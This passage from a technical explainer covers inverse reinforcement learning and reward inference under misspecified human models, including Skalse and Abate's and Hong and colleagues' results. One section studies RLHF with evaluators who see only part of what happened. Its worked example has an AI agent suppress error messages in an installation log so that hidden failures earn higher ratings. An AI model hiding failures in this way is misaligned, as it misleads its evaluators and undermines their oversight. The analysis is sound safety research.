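| Dynamics | Thinking that outcomes are more or less predictable than they are; optimism or pessimism |
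| Reward | Reacting too little to large amounts, and more to losses than to gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Undervaluing the future, planning only a few steps ahead, or hyperbolic discounting |

The biases in the second row are mistaken internal dynamics. An optimist's beliefs, for example, are

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\omega\,[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]\big)$$

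where a positive $\omega$ means optimism and a negative one pessimism. If two outcomes are equally likely, one is worth 1 and the other 0, and $\omega$ is 1, the optimist gives the better outcome a probability of 0.73. What the optimist believes depends on what the optimist wants, so an observer who gives beliefs and rewards independent priors has already misdescribed this agent.

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each reward function exactly. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 reward functions the same probability would score 4.16.

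When the person had a systematic bias and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the inferences were much worse than with the correct model. Some were worse than the prior, meaning that watching the person made the observer's estimate less accurate. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long record, but a systematic bias keeps shifting the estimate in the same direction. For example, a person in a grid world who planned at most four steps ahead went for a small reward nearby because the larger one was beyond that range. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

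In many cases, the observer did better than this by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. An observer who confused a short planning horizon with heavy discounting also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

An observer with the correct model could learn more from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, as in the earlier example of the optimist near a hole. In the main experiment, this was true of every bias at some strength, except the distorted reaction to gains and losses. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver with one of four possible reward functions had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 expected from guessing. A driver who planned only three steps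 ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and otherwise merged. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what an observer would get by narrowing four possibilities to two.

Chan and colleagues also prove that in some decision problems an observer can learn nothing about the reward from perfectly rational behaviour but can identify it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. As in the two-cage experiments, how often a person picks the worse option can show how much better the other one is.

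One proposal is to train people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the observer needs an accurate model of a bias to gain from it, and such a model is harder to get outside a simulation. Each simulated person had a single bias, whereas real people have a mixture.

### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did

AI developers infer goals from behaviour when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the developers then train the system to score well on it. The evaluators are the agents whose goals the program infers, and the usual method assumes that they know what the system did.

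Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of it, but the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such feedback teaches. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened, $G(\tau)$ its total reward, and $o(\tau)$ the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator has a belief $B$ about what happened, and judges the output by its expected reward under that belief:

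$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything will mistake $G_{\text{obs}}$ for $G$, so it rewards whatever looks good.

In one example, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the drivers. Stopping there is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure.

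| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average reward as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best because the evaluator scores each hidden failure at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, when it is really worth −5. Lang and colleagues call this effect on the evaluator deceptive inflation, whether or not the agent intends it. With these rewards, the learner stops favouring hiding errors only when the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure exceeds five in six.

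An evaluator who suspects hidden failures can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log without any mention of CUDA means a hidden failure. Stopping then looks worse to the evaluator than trying and visibly failing, so the learner rewards an attempt that will probably fail. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on a long, detailed report that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator doubts that the installation succeeded when the log doesn't mention it, the learner rewards turning on the report. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent gives up true reward to avoid looking worse than it is.

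When each event always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best, the evaluator must overestimate the policy that looks best more than the one that is best, or underestimate it less. This is because the policy that looks best has a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward.

Evaluators also have beliefs about what a system can do. Someone who watches a robot step onto a narrow ledge may approve if they expect it to keep its balance and disapprove if they expect it to fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which priming people to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. A learner that leaves out these beliefs will interpret the different preferences as a change in what people want.

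### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the learner knows $B$, it can look for a reward function that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases with simulated evaluators. The usual method never found the best policy, while the method that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the rewards.

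The failure was the case in the table above where the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, the true rewards of 11 and 11 fit the choices no better than 6 for success with errors visible and 16 for success with errors hidden. A learner that settled on 6 and 16 would conclude that the agent should hide errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, and no amount of feedback on the same logs will remove it.

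Nobody looking at a log of several thousand lines has a probability for every possible history behind it. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. If $w_k$ is how much the evaluator values feature $k$, $\lambda_k(\tau)$ is how much of it is really present and $\epsilon_k(o)$ is how much the evaluator thinks is present, then

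$$G(\tau) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\tau)\,w_k, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,w_k$$

The learner uses the evaluator's scores and $\epsilon$ to find the weights, then applies the weights to the real features.

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. She never thinks she has seen a flaw, so the learner can't infer from her scores how much she minds one, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the scores perfectly. Adding one block with a flaw that she notices solves the problem. Suppose she gives that block −3 and gives the block with the missed flaw 2, because she thinks it is simply valid. If validity is the only other feature she sees in either block, it is worth 2 and a flaw is worth −5. The learner can then correct her score for the block with the missed flaw from 2 to −3.

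An evaluator doesn't have to be right every time, but she has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. The learner has to identify the flaws she missed and account for her having missed them. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a richer set of features than the evaluator's, provided that this set can express every combination of values and feedback that hers can, and that the feedback leaves no ambiguity when the richer set is used.

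They propose taking these features from the internal activity of a large AI model. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's limited understanding. It could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable copy saved earlier in training. The learner would fit the weights to the evaluator's feedback using the stand-in's features, then apply them to the full model's features.

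Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they call the stand-in its most speculative part. Telling a model to think like a person may change what it writes without changing what it represents internally, so the stand-in might still register flaws that a person misses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that existing methods of modelling evaluators' beliefs require researchers to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

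Training a system to report what it knows, so that evaluators needn't guess, runs into the same difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if evaluators' mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, any robustly capable system trained on their feedback will report what the evaluators would believe instead of what is true. A belief model also depends on evaluators making predictable mistakes, so the pattern that would let a learner correct their feedback also lets the system it trains learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

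## How much error a small mismatch can cause

No behavioural model describes a real person exactly, so an observer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Suppose a woman can choose between action A, which gives a reward of either 500 or −500, and action B, which always gives 5. The real chance of getting 500 from A is 0.50, so A is worth 0 on average and B is better. But she thinks the chance is 0.51, so she values A at 0.51 × 500 − 0.49 × 500 = 10. That is 5 more than B, and with $\sigma = 1$ she chooses A more than 99 per cent of the time.

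An observer who assumes that she knows the real odds can explain this only with a reward function that makes A worth 5 more than B when the chance of winning is 0.50. The observer concludes that A is better for her, although at the real odds it is worse by 5. An assistant that relied on this conclusion would keep choosing A for her.

Her belief is wrong by only one percentage point, but winning and losing differ by 1,000, so the error shifts the value of A by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If A's outcomes were 1 and −1 instead, the same false belief would shift its value by only 0.02.

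The two main theoretical answers seem to conflict, partly because they treat the size of the rewards differently. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows rewards of any size and shows that even a tiny error about an agent's beliefs can lead to a badly wrong reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) limits the size of the rewards and shows that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

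### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The Euclidean distance between two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries, is not a reliable measure of how much the agent's preferences differ. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing which policies the agent prefers. If the rewards are very small, reversing their signs produces only a small distance, even though it reverses the agent's preferences.

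Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a yes-or-no test instead. Two reward functions pass one version of the test if they have the same optimal policies, and pass a stricter version if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions pass the stricter version exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

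A yes-or-no test can't tell a small error from a large one, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate switched to a measure called the STARC distance. To calculate it, first take all the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call this $c(R)$. Then divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results:

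$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|$$

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If $c(R)$ is zero, the agent is indifferent between all policies and the formula skips the division, so the agent is at a distance of 0.5 from any agent that has preferences. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 very large and say it corresponds to nearly unrelated (orthogonal) reward functions. By their formula, orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

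If someone switches from one policy to another because $R_2$ favours the second, but the true reward function is $R_1$, the loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance $d(R_1,R_2)$. This loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A large distance also means that some switch of this kind would cause a large loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

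The distance depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, because they determine what each policy leads to. In the two-action example, the observer's reward function ranks A above B at the real odds and the true reward function ranks B above A, so the distance is 1.

### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

Let $f$ be the observer's behavioural model and $g$ the way the agent really turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ "$\epsilon$-robust" to misspecification with $g$ if

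$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The definition also requires that the observer's error stay within $\epsilon$ when the model is right, that $f$ be able to explain every policy that $g$ produces, and that $f$ and $g$ differ. The guarantee has to hold for every reward function the agent might have and every one that the observer might settle on, so a single bad pair is enough to break it.

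The Boltzmann model passes this test when its only error is in the temperature $\sigma$, which sets how random the agent's choices are. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and an agent with $\sigma = 1$ therefore splits its choices 73 to 27. An observer who assumes $\sigma = 2$ will infer a difference of 2. All other differences double too, so the observer still ranks policies correctly and the distance is 0. The wrong scale would matter only if the observer wanted to weigh one agent's preferences against another's.

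The looser test from 2023 requires only the right optimal policies, so it tolerates much larger mismatches. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model (in the version whose agent doesn't foresee its own mistakes) passes this test with any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An agent that chooses the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random meets this condition, although it doesn't follow the Boltzmann model's softmax rule.

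For the stricter distance, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is $\epsilon$-robust exactly when the real agent behaves as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with a reward function no more than $\epsilon$ from the true one. In their longer paper, they calculate that this allows a change of about $2\epsilon$ times the length of $c(R)$, twice the figure in the conference version. A distance of 0.05 therefore allows a change of about 10 per cent. The false belief about action A is equivalent to an extra reward of 10 for A, which is twice the real difference between the two actions and far outside any such limit.

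An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal has no guarantee for small $\epsilon$. Reward functions that rank policies differently can share the same best policy, so the observer can infer the wrong reward function even when the agent is perfectly optimal.

### Any error in the dynamics or the discount factor

The same papers show that the Boltzmann model has no comparable tolerance for errors about what the agent believes. If the dynamics the observer assumes differ from the agent's internal dynamics, even for one action in one state, the model can't guarantee any distance below 0.5. The theorem covers every behavioural model in which redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

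The proof uses pairs of agents that behave alike. For the first agent, action A has a reward of 500 if she wins and −500 if she loses. For the second, the reward is 10 either way. If both believe the chance of winning is 0.51, both value A at 10 and make the same choices. But the real chance is 0.50, so A is actually worth 0 to the first agent and 10 to the second, which makes B better for the first and A better for the second. Their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart. Because the two behave identically, an observer infers the same reward function for both, and it must be at least 0.5 away from one of the true ones.

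This argument holds even if the observer knows that both women believe 0.51, because they would still make the same choices. Skalse and Abate point out that the limit applies to any behavioural model the observer might use. The theorem is therefore partly about identifiability, because an observer can't infer from choices made under a false belief what the agent would want under a true one, unless the observer knows something about the rewards in advance.

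Skalse and Abate give another example, in which a robot moves on a grid that it may believe is slippery. If the grid is slippery, trying to move right takes the robot straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move (the numbers are invented). Both average 1, so a robot that expects to slip behaves the same way under either. If the grid isn't slippery, trying to move right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

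A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause the same trouble through potential shaping. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 takes a detour through a station because the detour is worth 5 more to it than the direct route. An observer who assumes 0.91 might infer a reward function with a penalty of 905 for arriving at the station and a reward of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.91, the detour is worth 0.91 × 1,000 − 905 = 5, which fits the behaviour. At the agent's real discount factor, it is worth 0.90 × 1,000 − 905 = −5, so an agent with the inferred reward function would avoid the station.

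An observer who assumes a discount factor is unlikely to get it exactly right. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and programmers often choose an artificial agent's discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Both constructions need large rewards that nearly cancel out, and the smaller the error, the larger those rewards must be. An error of 0.01 in the woman's belief shifts the value of action A by 10 only if the rewards for winning and losing differ by 1,000. With an error of 0.001, they must differ by 10,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out such reward functions, but the observer then has to be sure of not ruling out the true one.

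### Small errors in the observed policy

An observer usually estimates a policy from a limited sample of choices, so the estimate is slightly wrong even if the behavioural model is perfect. A behavioural model is continuous if small changes to the rewards make only small changes to the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model, no limit on the policy error, however small, guarantees that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 1.

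The theorem relies on agents that are almost indifferent between their options. With $\sigma = 1$, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference does so 49.75 per cent of the time. The two reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, but the policies differ by only half a percentage point. An observer would need roughly 160,000 choices to be confident that either person had a preference.

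Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem. A reward function can contain large numbers and still leave an agent almost indifferent if most of it is potential shaping that cancels out. The observer would have to assume a minimum size for $c(R)$, the part that remains after the cancellation. This may be reasonable in practice, and Skalse and Abate accept that almost indifferent agents are probably uncommon.

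### A worst case and a bound

Hong and colleagues study a narrower case, in which the observer knows the form of the reward function and is missing only some parameters $\theta$, such as the position of a landing pad. The observer picks the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the recorded actions most likely under an assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, but the person's true policy is $\pi^*$, with parameters $\theta^*$. Hong and colleagues measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and reward error by the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

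Their first result is as discouraging as Skalse and Abate's. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour, they can construct a person who differs from the model by as little as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. The person picks 1, so the observer infers that they prefer high numbers. They actually prefer low numbers, but a quirk makes them a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny region around 1. If the region is a trillionth wide, fewer than one in a thousand of their choices will fall in it. The quirk therefore hardly changes the policy as a whole, even though it affects the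 one choice the observer saw.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to occur in practice, because the quirk has to match the particular actions in the record. They therefore look at the average over records that the person might produce, and add a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires that, as $\theta$ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability curve downwards everywhere, by at least some constant $c$. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition,

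$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the assumed model with the true parameters predicts the person's behaviour less well than a perfect model would, and the divergence measures the shortfall. No parameters can do better than a perfect model, so the best-fitting ones improve on the true ones by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity means that the fit worsens by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters. The squared distance between the true and best-fitting parameters is therefore at most $2/c$ times the divergence, which is the bound.

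The constant $c$ is small when behaviour barely responds to the parameter. Suppose action A either pays or loses an amount $x$, which the observer has to infer, and the observer knows that B pays 5. A woman who believes A will pay with probability 0.51 values it at $0.02x$, so her choices depend only weakly on $x$. Here $c$ is at most 0.0001, which makes $2/c$ at least 20,000. If $x$ is 500, an observer who thinks her probability is 0.505 has to infer an $x$ of 1,000 to explain her choices.

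For a person with false internal dynamics, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes and those the observer assumes. The divergence caused by an error in the discount factor has a similar limit. If the person believes the chance of winning is 0.51 and the observer assumes 0.50, $\Delta_P$ is 0.02, because the chances of winning and losing are each off by 0.01. A single choice has no later steps, so we omit the discount term. With stakes of 500, the limit is 2 × 2 × 500 × 0.02 = 40, and the actual divergence is about 4.9. If A pays or loses 1 and B pays 0.01, the limit falls to 0.08 and the actual divergence to about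 0.00005.

In longer problems the limit can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in Hong and colleagues' grid experiments, the limit is 75,000 times $\Delta_P$. Yet even a model that expected completely random moves would have a divergence of at most log 5, or 1.6. The limit is therefore useful only if the observer's probabilities are within about 0.00002 of the person's. Because it is a multiple of $\Delta_P$, however, the divergence must shrink to zero as the observer's assumptions about the dynamics become correct.

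### Experiments with simulated and real people

The experiments test whether errors stay small where the formulas are too loose to be informative. In three eight-by-four grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated a person who could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The cells between contained lava, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

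Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was a safer choice. Others discounted the future too heavily and stopped at the waypoint. The error in the inferred value of the goal increased with either bias, but less than proportionally to the divergence between the real and assumed policies. A small divergence never produced a large error. The same false belief caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, and it also changed behaviour more in that grid.

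The next tests used a version of the Lunar Lander game with continuous controls. The observer had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, choosing among 32 possibilities. Some simulated pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern as before.

For the last test, ten people played the game with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed the imitation program with a nearly optimal pilot. As the program's share of the mixture rose, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and no small error in the model led to a very large error in the position.

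This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The observer's model improved by moving straight towards the program that generated the behaviour, and at the end of the scale it matched that program by design. Researchers who improve a model of real people are more likely to fix one bias and leave another. If the two biases had been cancelling out, fixing only one would make the model's predictions worse. In every experiment, the observer also inferred a single number from a limited range, so the large cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs could not arise.

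### Why the two answers differ

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues (the bound) |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | Every true reward function and every inferred one that fits | The average over records of one person's behaviour |
| Possible rewards | Any number for each state, action and next state | A known formula with limited rewards and unknown parameters |
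| Distance between reward functions | How differently they rank policies, ignoring scale | Squared difference between parameters |
| Number of reward functions that fit best | Usually many | One, by assumption |
| Result of a small error about the agent's dynamics | The model can't guarantee any distance below 0.5 | The squared error is at most proportional to the error about the dynamics |

Limiting the size of the rewards would not be enough to reconcile them, because STARC ignores scale. Suppose A pays or loses 1 and B pays 0.01. The woman who believes 0.51 values A at 0.02 and slightly prefers it, so the observer again ranks the two actions in the wrong order. Choosing A now gives her only 0.01 less than B on average, and the squared error in the inferred value of A is tiny. But the STARC distance is still 1, as it was when the stakes were 500, because STARC compares the loss with the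 gap between the best and worst policies, which here is also 0.01. Whether the mistake is serious depends on whether anything more important is at stake.

Skalse and Abate criticise the use of squared distance because reward functions with similar entries can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had already conceded that better measures exist. They avoided measuring how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform, because small differences in the reward function cause large losses in some environments, and the observer may not know where the reward function will be used. Neither group offers a guarantee for arbitrary new environments.

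Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues had already argued that identifiability is a separate question from sensitivity to a wrong model. This is reasonable for many biases, but the two questions are hard to separate when the agent has false beliefs about the dynamics. The two women who value A at 10 for different reasons make the same choices, and an observer who assumes that only one reward function fits those choices has assumed from the start that the women don't differ.

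The third objection concerns strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate call opaque and largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple case that violates it. In a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is best if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Hong and colleagues argue, citing their experiments, that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they warn that an observer who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it.

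Skalse and Abate's results show that a large error is possible, but not how often it happens. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) overlooks this when it describes their earlier work as showing that a wrong behavioural model "almost always" produces incorrect reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest studying the probability of a large error when the agent's reward function comes from a realistic distribution, such as one that favours simple reward functions. That probability would depend on how often real agents have large rewards that nearly cancel out.

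### Results that narrow the gap

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the view that how large the error can be depends largely on limits on the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers an observer who wants a policy that will do well in a new environment under every reward function that fits the old behaviour. Without a limit on the rewards, the observer has no reason to prefer one policy over another, because for every policy, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss arbitrarily large.

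*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier single-agent result to groups of agents. If the observer has the wrong dynamics, at least one of the reward functions that fit is still close to the true one. Apart from a term for errors in the estimated policy, the gap between the two is at most the error in each probability multiplied by the value of the state it leads to, summed over states. In the example with stakes of 500, this limit is 0.01 × 500 + 0.01 × 500 = 10. An observer who assumes a chance of 0.50 could explain the woman's choices by supposing that A pays 510 or loses 490. Either figure is within about 2 per cent of the truth but still makes A look better than B. The result doesn't ensure that an algorithm will pick the closest of the reward functions that fit.

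*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) has a more hopeful result for small policy errors than Skalse and Abate's theorem. Its method removes the ambiguity in the reward function by fixing a reference point in advance. The resulting error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the logarithm of the estimated policy, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and by factors that depend on how well the data cover the relevant states. With a discount factor of 0.98, the first multiplier is 50. The bound limits only the size of the reward error, so the observer could still get an almost indifferent agent's preferences backwards.

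Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to combining the two approaches. Like Skalse and Abate, they measure how much true reward an agent would lose by following the inferred reward function. Like Hong and colleagues, they limit the possible reward functions, by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that both the weights and the features have known maximum sizes. The observer also sees the agent act under several sets of dynamics, and chooses which set to use next.

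If the agent understands each set of dynamics and otherwise fits the model, the largest loss across them shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues show that if the agent departs from the model, for example because the observer assumes the wrong temperature, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the agent's own suboptimality. A false belief that only slightly reduces the agent's expected reward therefore adds little to the bound on the observer's error, even if the agent's probabilities are far from the truth. To use this guarantee, the observer needs some idea of how much reward the agent loses through its mistakes, which is hard to judge without already knowing what the agent wants.

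## Detecting a mismatch and limiting its damage

An observer who has inferred a reward function usually checks first that it reproduces the agent's actions. That check is weak, because a reward function equal to the logarithm of the policy always passes it. In the umbrella example, this reward function reproduces the woman's 73 per cent exactly.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, no reward function makes the agent's choices more likely than this one. But anyone can write it down without learning why the woman takes her umbrella. Holding back some of her mornings as a test doesn't help, because the same percentage predicts those mornings too. Such a test can detect a model that fits chance variation in a small sample, but not one that has the wrong explanation.

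### Testing the method on simulated agents

An observer can pick a reward function and a set of beliefs, simulate an agent that has them, and see whether the method recovers them from a record as long as the real one. This test would expose the problem in the umbrella example. If the simulated woman thinks the chance of rain is 0.3 and values staying dry at 10, the method might return 0.6 and 5. The test also catches programming errors and can show that the record is too short.

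But the simulated agent follows the assumed model by design. In the closed café example, an observer who assumes that people know the opening hours would simulate people who know them and recover their tastes correctly. The method would pass the test even though it would still be wrong about the real woman.

A harder test simulates agents who break the assumptions. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who takes "goal" to mean where a route must end. She never considered routes that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so she demonstrated a long route through it. The robot assumed she had compared both kinds of route, and the rewards it inferred led it to collect 0.67 less true reward than if it had known which routes she considered.

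The robot's uncertainty was not a reliable warning. It was underconfident in this case, but in the trials with random sets of routes, a robot that assumed too few options was typically overconfident. Simulations like these also cover only the mistakes that a researcher thinks to include.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

A reward function that merely restates the agent's policy tends to fail when circumstances change, so a better test is to fit the model in one environment and predict behaviour in another. A suitable second environment can be hard to find. Rawat and Rust note that purely descriptive models can predict the effects of some policy changes if past policies varied enough, whereas models of preferences can address changes with no close precedent. But there are no data to test predictions about such changes. For example, we can't use Danish records to check whether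 a model correctly predicts what car owners would do under a low tax.

A wrong model can also pass a test of its predictions. The man with the bitter headache tablets is an example. His pharmacy switched, without telling him, to a brand that works half the time. He went on taking the tablet on 73 per cent of mornings, and the observer wrongly concluded that he doesn't mind headaches and likes the taste. If the pharmacy now switches to a brand that works a quarter of the time, again without telling him, the observer will correctly predict that he still takes the tablet on 73 per cent of mornings.

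The prediction fails only if someone tells him about the new brand. Preventing a headache is worth 2 to him and the taste is worth −1, so the log-odds fall to 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5. He then takes the tablet on 38 per cent of mornings, while the observer still expects 73 per cent. A test has to change what the agent knows, as well as what is true, to expose the observer's mistake about the agent's beliefs.

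When a prediction fails, the observer learns that something in the model is wrong but not which part. The inferred goals may be mistaken, or the agent may not yet understand the new environment.

### Rival models and assumptions that data can contradict

Comparing the fit of several models can rule some of them out, as Rust's test ruled out the model in which Harold Zurcher was short-sighted. It can't show that the best-fitting model is right, since all of them may share a false assumption. It also can't distinguish between models that predict the same choices.

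*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. Entering costs the firm 9, leaving brings in 10 from selling its equipment, and operating has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period. The firm's choices don't determine all three amounts, so researchers often set one to zero. If they assume the equipment is worth nothing, they infer an entry cost of −0.5, as though the firm were paid to enter. If they assume there are no fixed costs, they infer an entry cost of 113.5 and equipment worth 120. Both sets of estimates reproduce the firm's choices exactly.

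Another kind of data can sometimes contradict such an assumption. Scott estimated a model of whether American landowners plant crops, assuming that some of the costs of changing a field's use were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues later added farmland resale prices, treating them as a measure of what each field was worth to its owner, and rejected that assumption. Their test could also have rejected it because resale prices did not reflect owners' valuations.

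Occasionally a single action is enough to reveal a mismatch. Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person does something that the robot's model treats as impossible, the model must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on some safe default. But a Boltzmann-rational agent has some chance of taking any option in the assumed choice set, however bad, so an observer who uses that model can explain away any action in the set as noise.

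### Low apparent rationality as a warning

A model that can explain a person's behaviour only by assuming a lot of noise may be wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot estimate both what a person wanted and how rational the person appeared to be. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every goal the robot can represent, the real goal is probably not among them.

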